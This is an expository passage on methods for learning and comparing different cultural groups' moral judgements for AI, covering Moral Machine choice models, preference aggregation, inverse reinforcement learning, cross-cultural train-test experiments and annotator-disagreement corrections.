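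Adding up weights can also misrepresent how people choose. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted choice models to 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which the car was empty. When a baby in a stroller was crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat was crossing legally on the other side, 83% of people saved the baby. The choice model predicted 43%, because its learned penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the baby's advantage over the cat. People seem to treat a choice between a human and a pet as a special case in which it barely matters who is crossing legally.

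Adding terms for six special cases like this raised the model's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, close to the 77.4% of a neural network. Most of the remaining errors probably come from people disagreeing with each other, which no single set of weights can capture, since even the network did little better. Agrawal and colleagues pooled all countries, but special cases also matter when comparing countries. If people in one country apply a special rule for pets and people in another don't, a purely additive model may wrongly show a difference in respect for the law.

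### Individual weights within a group

The typical visitor made only about 14 choices, too few to estimate 18 weights, the number in the model of Kim and colleagues. Their solution is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person as a member of a group and lets the group's data fill in what the person's own choices leave uncertain:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is the list of person i's weights, w_g is the group's average, and Σ_g describes how weights vary among the group's members, including which weights vary together. If people who care a lot about babies also tend to care about pregnant women, a person's choice about a baby helps to predict their choice about a pregnant woman. The model estimates all these quantities at the same time. Kim and colleagues illustrate it by using 1,287 choices from 99 Danish respondents to estimate weights for the group and for each person.

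For a single weight, the estimate is roughly an average of the person's own result and the group's, and the more certain of the two counts for more:

estimate = (x ÷ s² + w_g ÷ t²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ t²)

where x is the weight that the person's choices suggest, s is its standard error, and t is the standard deviation within the group. Suppose someone's choices suggest a weight of 2.0 for a child, with a standard error of 1.0, and the standard deviation within each country is 0.5. If the person lives in country B, where the average is 0.7, the estimate is 0.96. In country A, where the average is 1.8, it is 1.84. Two people who made exactly the same choices thus get very different estimates because of where they live. With sixteen times as many choices, the standard error falls to 0.25, and the estimates move much closer together, to 1.74 and 1.96.

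Using a model that draws on national averages to estimate individuals' values is a sensible way to predict with little data, but its claims about individuals partly reflect those averages. A team that uses such a model to compare countries should report the group weights and the spread around them, because individual estimates from short sessions would make each country look more uniform than it is.

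Kim and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to respondents' first eight choices and using it to predict their next five. Its predictions improved as the sample grew from 4 people to 128, but the predictions of a version that treated every person as unrelated did not. Because the researchers assumed that each random sample was one group, the test shows that other people's choices help to predict a person's own, but not whether compatriots' choices help more than those of people from other countries.

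### One rule for 1.3 million voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a single rule for everyone. They collected 18.3 million choices from 1,303,778 people and estimated 23 weights for each person, with a choice model much like the one above. They then averaged each weight across people in advance, because there would be no time to evaluate 1.3 million models just before a crash. In a dilemma, the system uses these averages to calculate each option's utility and picks the option with the highest.

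With two options, the averaged rule picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time, so little is lost in the averaging. This figure doesn't measure how often the rule agrees with real people, since each individual model was learned from about 14 choices. In a simulation with ten features, learning from 30 choices per voter led to the right collective decision 84.3% of the time, and learning from 100 raised this to 92.4%.

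The hierarchical model can give each country its own average and measure the variation around it, whereas the voting system averages all voters together regardless of country. A Japanese voter and a Brazilian voter each contribute one list of weights, so countries with more visitors have more influence. A team could use the same method to average within each country instead, which would produce 130 rules, one per country.

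Averaging weights also differs from taking a majority vote on each item, as teams often do with text labels. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed averaging for two groups whose members agree among themselves. They treated each group's weights as a vector and used the angle between the two vectors to measure how far the groups differ. If dilemmas vary evenly in all directions, the share on which the groups disagree is that angle divided by 180°. For countries A and B above, the angle is about 25°, so they would disagree on about 14% of dilemmas.

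Under a majority vote, the smaller group would lose every dispute. Averaging lets it win some, but fewer than its share of the population. In this model, a minority of 30% does as follows:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

So a minority loses the most influence when its values are most distinctive, which is when one common rule suits it least. This calculation assumes that everyone answers honestly. Feffer and colleagues prove that if people exaggerate their preferences to influence the average, the majority can always get exactly the rule it wants. They also consider applying the weights of one randomly chosen person, which would give the minority its fair share of wins but leave life-and-death decisions to chance.

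### Finding the groups in the choices

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing the single average with a few models. A team then has to assign each person to a model, and it can use people's choices to do so. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) applied this idea to 388 people in Switzerland who had each chosen between two train routes nine times. The algorithm could form up to three groups, each with its own weights, and it put about 262 of the travellers in a group whose choices mainly reflected comfort.

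Researchers could apply the method to moral dilemmas instead of train journeys to test whether country is a useful way to group people. If they ran it on the Moral Machine data and each group it found contained a similar mix of nationalities, separate national models would miss the main divisions of opinion.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach from single choices to sequences of actions and tested it on simulated societies. The method assumes that everyone roughly agrees on what each value means and that people differ only in how much weight they give it. This is plausible within a profession such as medicine but a strong assumption across cultures. Two groups may both care about politeness but disagree about whether a kiss on the cheek is polite. A model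 with one shared definition of politeness would have to treat this disagreement as a difference in how much each group cares about politeness, which would make its weights misleading.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

All these methods ask people to choose between options that researchers have laid out. Inverse reinforcement learning needs only a record of what people did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation a score, and the program learns the actions that earn the most. The inverse version starts with the actions and looks for a reward function that would explain them:

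1. Start with an arbitrary reward function.
2. Train an agent to earn as much of that reward as it can.
3. Compare how often the agent and the people end up in each situation.
4. Raise the reward for situations that people reached more often than the agent did, and lower it for those they reached less often.
5. Repeat until the agent behaves like the people.

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this method to learn altruism from two groups in the United States, as part of an argument that AI should pick up local values much as a child does. They recruited 190 adults who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver as many onion soups as possible. A computer program controlled another cook in the next kitchen, though players didn't know this.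 That cook had a longer walk to fetch onions and kept signalling for help. Players could help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time and so reduced their score.

In the first round, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered and Latino participants shared 0.24. Sharing varied widely within both groups, with standard deviations of 0.21 and 0.28, so the gap between the averages is about 0.4 standard deviations. If sharing followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White one about 61% of the time.

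The researchers extracted 2,958 short sequences from this round, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when they either put it in their own pot or shared it by putting it on the bridge. Only 476 ended in sharing. The researchers learned one reward function from each group's sequences, one from all the sharing sequences and one from all the cooking sequences. To compare the four, they divided the average reward for sharing an onion by the average reward for cooking with it. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the White-trained agent and the agent trained only on cooking.

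The learned rewards can also be inspected directly. Relative to a reward of 1 for having onions in one's own pot, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino-trained model and 0.08 in the White-trained one. Latino participants shared only 1.7 times as many onions per soup, and the reward for sharing also depends on other features, such as whether there is an onion on the bridge. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that they valued helping more than three times as much. The researchers report one reward function per group and don't estimate how much these values would change if different people from the same group had played.

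### Limits of the cooking-game evidence

The two groups also differed in gender balance. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino ones, and men shared more than women did. Oliveira and colleagues report that the gender effect was twice as large as the cultural effect. The cultural effect remained significant when they controlled for age, gender and political views, but it was significant only in the first round.

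Most of the variation in sharing was between individuals within the same cultural group. The test statistic that Oliveira and colleagues report for the first round implies that cultural group accounted for only about 4% of the variance. Each agent learned from its whole group's data, so it can reproduce the group's average but can't represent the Latino participants who shared nothing or the White participants who shared a lot.

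Recent experience also affected how much people shared. In the second round, the participants moved to the harder kitchen, where half of them met a computer cook that gave them onions. Back in the easier kitchen, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. One minute of help from the computer cook thus changed behaviour by at least as much as the difference between the groups. A reward function learned from a single round can't separate lasting values from such influences.

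Different motives can produce the same behaviour. A player who ignores the other cook may be selfish, may not have noticed the signal or may be struggling with the controls. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that rewards learned from behaviour alone may identify the best actions but rank the others badly. They prefer to ask people which of two sequences of actions better fits a value.

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that copied each group's moves would also have reproduced the difference in the original kitchen. But learned rewards can guide behaviour in new situations, so the researchers tested them in six new kitchen layouts. In some, sharing took fewer steps than cooking, and in others it took as many or more. The Latino-trained agent had the higher sharing ratio in all six. The researchers didn't compare these results with people playing the same layouts, so the tests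 show that the same agent consistently shared more, but not that either agent predicted its group's behaviour.

They also applied the rewards to a new task, in which an agent repeatedly decides whether to keep its money or give some to a poorer agent. The researchers translated the features by hand, so that "the other cook has an onion" became "the other agent has the resource", and kept the values of 0.27 and 0.08. The Latino-trained agent donated more often, as one would expect, because its reward for the other agent having money was more than three times as large. No people played this game either.

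It is uncertain whether real people who share onions in the soup game would be as generous with money. The participants received a flat payment of about two dollars, so sharing an onion reduced their score but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues cite a study of Maasai men in East Africa, who played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If describing a game differently can change how people play it, rewards learned from one cooking game are weak evidence of how a group would behave in other settings.

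## Training on one group's labels and testing on another's

If a group's labels contain something particular to that group, a model trained on them should predict the group's judgements better than a model trained on other people's labels. Oliveira and colleagues couldn't check this in their new kitchen layouts, because no people played them. With moral labels, researchers can easily check it by training one model on each group's labels, testing every model on every group's held-out labels, and putting the scores in a train-test grid.

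Group A from the first example condemns lateness and group B condemns greeting the host with a kiss. Their grid looks like this:

| | Tested on A's labels | Tested on B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A's labels | 100% | 50% |
| Trained on B's labels | 50% | 100% |

The own-group advantage is how much better a model does on a group's test when trained on that group's labels rather than the other group's. Here it is 50 points in each column. The comparison has to be within a column because the scores in a row come from two different tests, one of which may be easier.

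A single column can also mislead. If group A's annotators were careful and group B's were careless, A's labels might train the better model for both tests. Suppose each score is the sum of four parts:

accuracy = baseline + quality of the training set + ease of the test + m, if the groups match

The advantage on A's test is then m plus A's lead in quality, and the advantage on B's test is m minus that lead. Their average is m, the benefit of matching. If the advantage is 20 points on A's test and −10 on B's, m is only 5 points and A's lead in quality is 15.

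It also helps to know how large an advantage to expect. Suppose two groups give different verdicts on a share d of the items, and each model predicts its own group's verdicts with accuracy a, whether or not the groups agree. The other group's model is right when it predicts its own group correctly on an agreed item or incorrectly on a disputed one, so its accuracy is a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d. Subtracting this from a gives

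own-group advantage = d(2a − 1)

If the groups disagree on 10% of items and the models are 85% accurate, the advantage is 7 points. With perfect models, it would be 10 points. An advantage much larger than the share of disputed items must have a cause other than that disagreement.

### Crossing the labellers with the language

The Japanese and English commonsense datasets differ in both their language and who labelled them. To separate these differences, Jinnai machine-translated each dataset into the other's language. This produced four training sets of 14,000 items, with either Japanese labels or labels from the United States, Canada and Britain, each paired with text in Japanese or English. He fine-tuned three Japanese language models on each set, using a method that trains a model to give the annotators' verdict a higher probability than its opposite. He then tested the models on the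 Japanese dataset's test set and on 2,000 short sentences from ETHICS, the English dataset.

These are the results for CALM2, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training labels | Language of the training text | Japanese test | English test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (three worked examples) | – | 55.6% | 75.4% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 78.4% | 46.6% |
| Japanese | English | 67.7% | 76.7% |
| Anglophone | Japanese | 49.1% | 77.5% |
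| Anglophone | English | 53.4% | 78.3% |

On the Japanese test, models trained on Japanese labels scored 29.3 points higher than models trained on anglophone labels when both training sets were in Japanese, and 14.3 points higher when both were in English. The language was the same within each comparison, so it can't explain the whole advantage.

On the English test, training on anglophone labels beat training on Japanese labels by 30.9 points when the training text was in Japanese, but by only 1.6 points when it was in English, which is within the margin of error for 2,000 sentences. The Japanese annotators' verdicts were the same in both comparisons, and translating the sentences would not have removed a clash between those verdicts and anglophone morality. The 46.6% is therefore weak evidence about Japanese moral views.

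The Japanese text alone doesn't explain the failure either, because anglophone labels in Japanese produced a score of 77.5%. Only the combination of Japanese sentences and Japanese text made CALM2 fail. One possible reason is the test's design. Jinnai wrote the instructions in Japanese even for the English test and interpreted by hand any answers that ignored the requested format. A model that had seen only Japanese sentences during fine-tuning may have struggled with English ones under Japanese instructions.

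The advantage on the Japanese test is also too large to come mostly from differences in moral opinion. At an accuracy of 78.4%, the formula gives a disagreement rate of 52% for an advantage of 29.3 points, so Anglophone annotators would have to reject the Japanese verdict on about half of the sentences. Yet Ohashi and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, given one worked example, matched 93.8% of the same Japanese labels, and Jinnai cites a score of 95% for GPT-4 on short ETHICS sentences. GPT-4 models could hardly do so well on both tests if the two sets of labels conflicted that often, although they may adapt their answers somewhat to the language of the question.

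A more likely explanation is that the model trained on anglophone labels cannot reliably predict anglophone opinion about Japanese sentences, as the formula assumes it can. Its training set had no sentences about offering boxes or public baths. Each group labelled its own items, so CALM2 learned the topics and phrasing of the Japanese test from the Japanese training set, along with the moral judgements.

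Knowledge of Japanese customs can account for only a small part of the gap. Ohashi and colleagues found that 244 of the 3,992 test sentences require an understanding of specifically Japanese words and phrases. Even if Japanese labels raised accuracy on these from zero to 100%, overall accuracy would rise by only 6 points. These sentences are still the best place to look for a cultural effect, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell to 83.6% on them. For example, it misjudged taking a potted plant to someone in hospital, which Japanese annotators called unacceptable.

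### Results that don't fit

The other two models had different patterns. This table shows the own-group advantage in percentage points, with the language of the training text in brackets:

| Model | Japanese test (Japanese) | Japanese test (English) | English test (Japanese) | English test (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALM2 | 29.3 | 14.3 | 30.9 | 1.6 |
| llm-jp | 12.6 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Swallow | 2.6 | 5.5 | −11.8 | −2.6 |

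Japanese labels helped on the Japanese test in all six comparisons, which is the most consistent result in the study. The labels were the same each time, but the advantage ranged from 3 to 29 points, so its size depends heavily on the model.

The English results for llm-jp aren't usable as evidence about culture, because the model evidently never learned to do the task in English. It scored below 50% on the English test after every kind of training, including 40.9% after training on the English dataset itself.

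Swallow did better on the English test after training on the Japanese dataset than after training on the English one. Jinnai suggests that Swallow transfers well between languages because its developers built it from Llama 2, a model trained mostly on English text. That could explain why Japanese training helped, but not why it helped more than English training did.

Item length may be part of the explanation. Ohashi and colleagues report that the commonsense part of ETHICS has about 10,000 short scenarios, so at least 4,000 of the 14,000 English training items must have been long Reddit posts. The Japanese items and both tests were all short, so the Japanese training set was closer in length to the English test than the English training set was.

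Jinnai concludes that transfer may be harder between cultures than between languages. His main evidence is that, on the Japanese test, all three models scored higher when trained on Japanese labels in English than on anglophone labels in Japanese, though the 0.8-point difference for Swallow could easily be chance. The English test gives his conclusion almost no support. If it held generally, training on anglophone labels in Japanese should produce higher scores on that test than training on Japanese labels in English. The scores were 0.8 points higher for CALM2 and 3.2 higher for llm-jp, but 1.7 lower for Swallow.

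Each score also comes from a single training run, and the models generated their answers with some randomness. It is therefore unclear how many of the smaller differences would reappear if the experiment were repeated.

In a further experiment, CALM2 improved on the Japanese test without training on any Japanese moral labels. Jinnai translated real users' English requests to chatbots into Japanese, had CALM2 write two answers to each, and used a reward model to choose the better one. The reward model's own training data was about 40% English, 40% Spanish and 0.4% Japanese. Training CALM2 on the resulting general preferences raised its score on the Japanese test from 55.6% to 72.1%, compared with 78.4% after training on Japanese moral labels. The general training therefore produced a gain of 16.5 points, compared with 22.8 from the moral labels, probably because it made the model better at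 following instructions.

After this training, accuracy on ETHICS fell from 75.4% to 61.2%, according to the paper's table. The results section attributes the fall to the model's declining command of English. The paper's conclusion incorrectly states that accuracy improved on both tests.

### Keeping the labels and changing the language

A more direct way to measure the effect of language is to translate the items and keep their labels. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) did this with about 50,000 English posts from Reddit and Twitter. Annotators had marked each post for the five moral concerns that Ren and colleagues modelled, with purity called sanctity. Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, translated the posts into Polish for about 200 dollars.

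He then trained classifiers on each version and compared their AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random post that expresses a concern than to a random post that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC of the Polish and English classifiers typically differed by only 0.01 to 0.02.

Skórski's result suggests that translation with a current model should only slightly reduce a classifier's performance, at least between English and Polish. Jinnai used a 2021 translation system, so some of the language effects in his grid may be translation errors that newer systems would avoid. But Skórski's Polish posts kept the labels of people who had read them in English, so his experiment doesn't test whether cultural differences would have led Polish annotators to choose different labels.

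Cheng and Hale (2025), in *Beyond English*, tested models against labels from Chinese annotators. The task was to decide which of the same five concerns a sentence from a Chinese news site expressed. The researchers had about 71,000 English-language examples for training, and they tried using them in several ways. In the table, the last column multiplies the accuracy they report by the share of sentences for which the model named a concern:

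| Method | F1 | Named a concern | Right, out of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English classifier, with the test translated into English | 0.47 | 100% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 with a few worked examples | 0.53 | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the English examples | 0.65 | 62% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the examples in Chinese translation | 0.72 | 68% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on both versions | 0.74 | 72% | 54% |

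The adjustment is necessary because the F1 scores seem to leave out sentences on which the model named no concern. The last row reports 75% accuracy, which is impossible if the model answered only 72% of the sentences and the rest counted as errors. Cheng and Hale conclude that fine-tuned language models clearly outperform translating the test, but the best model's lead shrinks to about 4 points once the missing answers count as errors.

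One result still holds after the adjustment. Translating the training examples into Chinese raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 50%. The labels still came from annotators of English text, so the gain is due to language alone.

The best model had an F1 of 0.85 for care and 0.79 for fairness, but only 0.42 for authority and 0.43 for sanctity. The researchers read through the errors and found that Chinese annotators tended to treat respect and care for one's parents as a matter of authority, while models often labelled it only as care. The annotators linked the government to loyalty, while the models linked it to authority or fairness. The annotators also linked corrupt officials to sanctity, which the models rarely did.

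These look like real cultural differences, though some of the association between government and loyalty may come from how the Chinese labels were made rather than from how Chinese readers understand the sentences. The sentences already had labels from a scheme based on China's official "core socialist values", such as patriotism and dedication, and five Chinese speakers matched that scheme's categories to the five moral concerns. The score for sanctity is also imprecise, because only 247 of the almost 7,500 examples had that label.

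Adding Chinese labels did not always help. XLM-T, a smaller multilingual model already trained on the English examples, improved its F1 for loyalty from 0.62 to 0.80 after training on 2,200 Chinese examples. Its F1 for fairness first fell from 0.50 to 0.46 and began to recover only after 1,100 examples. Llama got worse at recognising care, fairness and sanctity, and had not properly recovered after 1,000 Chinese examples. A team with only a few hundred labels from a group could therefore find no advantage in training on them, even if the group's judgements were distinctive.

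### Leaving one country out

With three or more groups, a team can also train on all but one and test on the group it left out. Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) did this in *GENDIS* with 9,600 YouTube comments, 3,200 each from channels popular in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Three annotators from each country decided whether a comment referred to gender and, if so, whether its stance was negative, positive or neutral. Negative comments included restrictive norms such as "Real men don't cry", so labelling stance involves some moral judgement.

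The table shows the macro F1 of SetFit, a method for training classifiers on small datasets:

| Trained on | Training comments (approximate) | Refers to gender? | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same country | 2,560 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| All three countries | 7,680 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| The other two countries | 6,400 | 0.75 | 0.47 |

Training on comments from the same country gave much better results than training on comments from the other two, even though it used well under half as many. Koch and colleagues reasonably conclude that the amount of data isn't the problem. They also attribute the drop to cross-cultural difference, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

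Each country's annotators labelled only comments from their own country, and the languages differed between countries. Hindi appeared in 46% of the Indian comments and Swahili in 51% of the Kenyan ones. A classifier trained on comments from Kenya and Nigeria would have seen very little Hindi, and the score for detecting references to gender was lowest, at 0.69, when India was left out of training. Even when SetFit was trained on comments from all three countries, it scored 0.90 on this task for English comments and 0.73 for comments in a single local language.

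The guidelines were also largely prescriptive, which makes a purely moral explanation even less likely. A useful next step would be to repeat the test with only English comments. If the drop persisted, unfamiliar languages could not explain it, but different topics and slang still could.

Pooling the three countries lowered SetFit's score by only 0.01 on the first task and 0.03 on the second. XLM-R, another multilingual classifier, scored slightly higher on stance with pooling, at 0.61 compared with 0.58. If the countries had often given opposite labels to similar comments, pooling should have lowered scores more for a model with no information about where a comment came from. But a comment's language usually reveals its country, so a pooled model could have learned separate rules for Hindi and Swahili comments.

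### Predicting countries missing from the training data

An earlier study, *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models* (Ramezani and Xu, 2023), appears to show that moral knowledge transfers easily to new countries. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model that was already old at the time, on World Values Survey answers written as sentences of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]". They tested the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to endings such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable", and correlated the resulting scores with the average answers of 55 countries on 19 topics.

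| Test | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| 11 countries missing from the training data | 0.225 | 0.759 |
| 4 topics missing from the training data | 0.286 | 0.508 |
| English speakers' ratings of 100 other acts | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because the model could have scored well by ignoring the country's name and giving each topic's world average. When the 11 countries were missing from training, the model still saw how 44 others rated every topic, and the topics differ greatly in how acceptable people find them. For example, violence against other people gets low ratings almost everywhere, while divorce gets higher ones in many countries.

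The correlation from that strategy is roughly

r = √(variance between topics ÷ total variance)

If differences between topics account for 58% of the variance in the ratings, a model that predicts each topic's world average for every country gets a correlation of 0.76, the same as the fine-tuned GPT-2. Ramezani and Xu don't report this baseline, so their result can't show how much GPT-2 learned about particular countries. One way to measure that would be to subtract each topic's world average from both the ratings and the predictions, then correlate the differences. Another would be to swap the countries' names, since a model that uses the names should do worse with the wrong ones.

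Some evidence suggests that the model did more than repeat averages. Its scores varied more between countries on topics that countries actually disagree about more, with a correlation of 0.893 when the researchers held out random pairs of countries and topics. But a model could learn that countries disagree about divorce and still be wrong about which ones accept it.

The result for unseen topics is lower, but it is harder to dismiss because the training data contained no average for those topics that the model could copy. However, the result is based on only four topics, and a different four might have given a quite different figure.

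Ramezani and Xu interpret the model's drop in performance on English speakers' ratings as a trade-off between predicting many cultures' norms and predicting one culture's norms well. Alternatively, fine-tuning on thousands of sentences about 19 topics could have damaged the model's judgement of other acts, whichever countries the answers came from. Training a second copy on American answers alone would help to separate these explanations.

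Larger models have since made the original figures obsolete. In *EvalMORAAL* (2025), the best of 20 models had correlations of at least 0.85 with survey ratings. High correlations still need to be compared with the topic averages, because a model can predict those averages very well while missing the differences between countries. Newer models can lose these differences too. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) fine-tuned newer models on survey answers from 12 countries, tested them on questions they hadn't seen, and found that this kind of training erases variation between cultures, a problem called cultural flattening.

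### A cleaner experiment

None of these studies trains otherwise identical models on different groups' labels for the same items and then tests every model on every group's labels. Lee and colleagues' hate speech dataset would allow this, but they tested each country's model only on that country's labels. That covers five of the 25 possible pairings of model and country, and they could have tested the other 20 with the same models.

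The design proposed earlier for the United States, Nigeria and Japan can be used to train a model on one country's moral labels and test it on another's. The first comparison should be between the American and Nigerian labels, because it needs no translation.

1. Train one model on the American labels and one on the Nigerian labels. Use the same starting model, the same 3,000 training scenarios and the same number of labels from each country, so that only the verdicts differ.
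2. Keep near-identical scenarios, such as the paired sentences in the Japanese dataset, together when dividing the data. A model that trains on one half of a pair has an unfair head start on the other.
3. Repeat the training with at least five random seeds, which set the order of the examples and other chance elements. Ohashi and colleagues did this for their Japanese classifiers. Report the average and the spread.
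4. Test both models on both countries' labels and average the two own-group advantages.
5. Shuffle the annotators' countries, keeping each person's labels together, and run the whole procedure again, including the testing. About twenty shuffles would show how large an advantage arises when the groups have nothing in common.

The shuffled groups matter because a few strict people in one group can affect both its training labels and its test labels, which gives a model trained on that group an advantage when tested on it, even without any cultural difference. Recruiting separate people to label the test scenarios would prevent this.

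A model can also do better on its own country's test because one country is stricter overall. If Nigerians called more acts wrong than Americans did but ranked them in the same order, each model would do best on its own country's test by labelling acts wrong at the right rate. AUROC doesn't depend on that rate, so an advantage in accuracy that disappears in AUROC comes from a difference in strictness. A team could handle that difference by adjusting one model's threshold instead of training two models.

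Comparisons with Japan also involve a difference in language. The team can train two models on the Japanese labels, one with the scenarios in Japanese and one with them in English, then test both models in each language. The instructions should be in the same language as the scenarios, unlike in Jinnai's tests. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) separates the effects of language further by varying the language of a moral dilemma independently of the language the model reasons in.

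The experiment can detect only fairly large differences. If two countries' majority verdicts differ on 10% of scenarios and the models are 85% accurate, the expected advantage is 7 points. With 600 test scenarios and two models that give different answers on a quarter of them, the standard error is about 2 points, so a 7-point advantage would be easy to distinguish from noise. If the countries differ on only 3% of scenarios, the expected advantage is 2 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

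Testing on more of the scenarios on which the countries disagree would make a small difference easier to detect. But the team has to choose those scenarios using labels from one set of annotators and score the models against labels from another. If the team uses the same labels for both, it will pick some scenarios on which the countries seem to differ only because of chance, and those chance differences will also affect the models' scores.

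## Measuring how far outputs diverge and which groups are served worse

Once a team has trained its models, it can calculate their output divergence and performance gap. For the same N inputs, the output divergence between two models is

D = (inputs on which the models give different verdicts) ÷ N

and the performance gap between groups A and B is

G = accuracy of A's model on A's labels − accuracy of B's model on B's labels

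As the example of kissing and lateness showed, neither the divergence D nor the gap determines the other. The labels and the models' errors only limit D. Let d be the share of items on which the groups' labels differ, and let e_A and e_B be the shares that each model gets wrong by its own group's labels, so that the gap is e_B − e_A. The two models can give different verdicts only where the labels differ or at least one model errs, so D can't exceed d + e_A + e_B. By similar reasoning, it can't fall below d − e_A − e_B. If the labels differ on 12% of items and each model gets 15% wrong, the gap is zero, but the divergence could be anything from 0 to 42%.

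When everyone gets the same model, the divergence is zero, but the gap can be as large as d. Where the groups' labels agree, the model is right for both groups or wrong for both. Where they differ and there are only two possible verdicts, it is right for exactly one group. If its verdict matches group A's on a share s of the disputed items, then

G = d(2s − 1)

In the hate speech dataset of Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the American labels and 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. The two countries disagreed on at most about 23% of the posts, so GPT-4 must have matched the American label on at least 63% of the disputed ones. The figure would be 50% if it favoured neither country.

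### Subtracting the noise

In this invented example, groups A and B label 12% of items differently. A model trained on group A's labels and one trained on an equal-sized sample of group B's labels differ on 17% of items. Two models trained on separate samples from the same group differ on 9%, so the team can attribute only the other 8 points to the change of group.

The 9% is the noise baseline. A different set of annotators, or a different order of training examples, will change a model's verdicts on borderline items even if nobody's morals have changed.

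A team can measure the baseline and the divergence between groups together by randomly splitting each group's annotators into halves and training a model on each half, giving A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂. The baseline is the average of the divergence between A₁ and A₂ and the divergence between B₁ and B₂. The divergence between groups is the average over the four pairs that combine an A model with a B model. Every model should learn from the same number of labels, because smaller samples make noisier models. If the baseline came from models trained on half of each group's labels and the comparison between groups used models trained on all of them, the baseline would be too high and would hide part of the difference.

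Subtracting the baseline slightly understates the difference between the groups, because noise also makes models agree by accident on disputed items. If noise flips verdicts at random, the models' typical verdicts differ on

excess ÷ (1 − 2 × baseline) = 0.08 ÷ 0.82 = 9.8% of items

With 600 test items, the standard error of the excess is about 2 points. This doesn't include the variation from randomly splitting the annotators into halves, so the team should repeat the split several times.

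The excess also contains every other difference between the two samples, such as their recruitment platforms.

### Scores when annotators disagree

A performance gap can appear even when both models always predict the majority view in their country, because a majority vote of three annotators sometimes misses that view. If a share p of the country holds it, the vote matches it with probability p²(3 − 2p), which is 97% for p = 90% and 78% for p = 70%. The agreement ceiling, which is the score a perfect model would get, is therefore 19 points lower in a country where opinion on every item splits 70 to 30 than in one where it splits 90 to 10.

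In GENDIS, the dataset of YouTube comments, agreement on stance (negative, positive or neutral) varied widely between countries. The table compares it with the F1 of two models, SetFit, trained on all three countries' labels, and GPT-5 Nano, which had no training on them:

| | India | Kenya | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on stance (alpha) | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Comments about gender | 1,470 | 1,350 | 1,623 |
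| Of these, no majority on stance | 14 | 42 | 306 |
| SetFit, stance F1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 Nano, stance F1 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Both models scored highest in Nigeria, despite the low agreement there. The likely reason is that Koch and colleagues scored stance only on comments where at least two annotators agreed. This removed 19% of the Nigerian comments about gender and 1% of the Indian ones, so the Nigerian score leaves out many of the hardest cases. They also advise caution about the Nigerian scores. If a model had scored lower in Nigeria, an analyst might have concluded that it neglected Nigerians, but the low agreement could also have explained the result.

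Low agreement can come from gaps in language knowledge rather than different values. The Nigerian annotators reported knowing English, Hausa and Yoruba, but 7% of the Nigerian comments contained Igbo. One phrase they disagreed on was *nwanyi oma*, Igbo for "good woman". Annotators could use translation tools, but a literal translation may not show whether a phrase is praise or just a description.

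A team can correct for disagreement by measuring how well people predict their compatriots:

1. Set one annotator aside and take the majority verdict of the others on each item.
2. Score that annotator against the majority, and score the model against the same majority.
3. Repeat this for every annotator. Call the average human score h and the average model score m.
4. Find c, the score of a program that always gives the group's most common label.
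5. Calculate (m − c) ÷ (h − c), the share of the possible improvement over that program that the model achieves.

Suppose the model for group A scores 81%, A's annotators score 90%, and always giving the most common label scores 60%. For group B, the figures are 74%, 80% and 60%. The models' raw scores differ by 7 points, but both corrected scores are 0.70, because each model covers 70% of the distance from the most-common-label score to the annotators' score. The model for group B is less accurate only because B's annotators are harder to predict.

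A corrected score can exceed 1, because a model trained on many people's labels may predict the majority better than one person does. With three annotators per item, as in GENDIS, the two who remain in step 1 can tie, so the team should score against each of them separately. It should also keep the items the annotators disagree on and compare the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes.

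Lee and colleagues made a simpler correction, using only posts on which all of a country's annotators agreed. GPT-4 matched 95.3% of these labels for the United States and 87.1% for Singapore. The gap grew from 6 points to 8, so disagreement among Singaporeans doesn't seem to explain it. But each country has its own set of unanimous posts, and Singapore's may be harder to classify.

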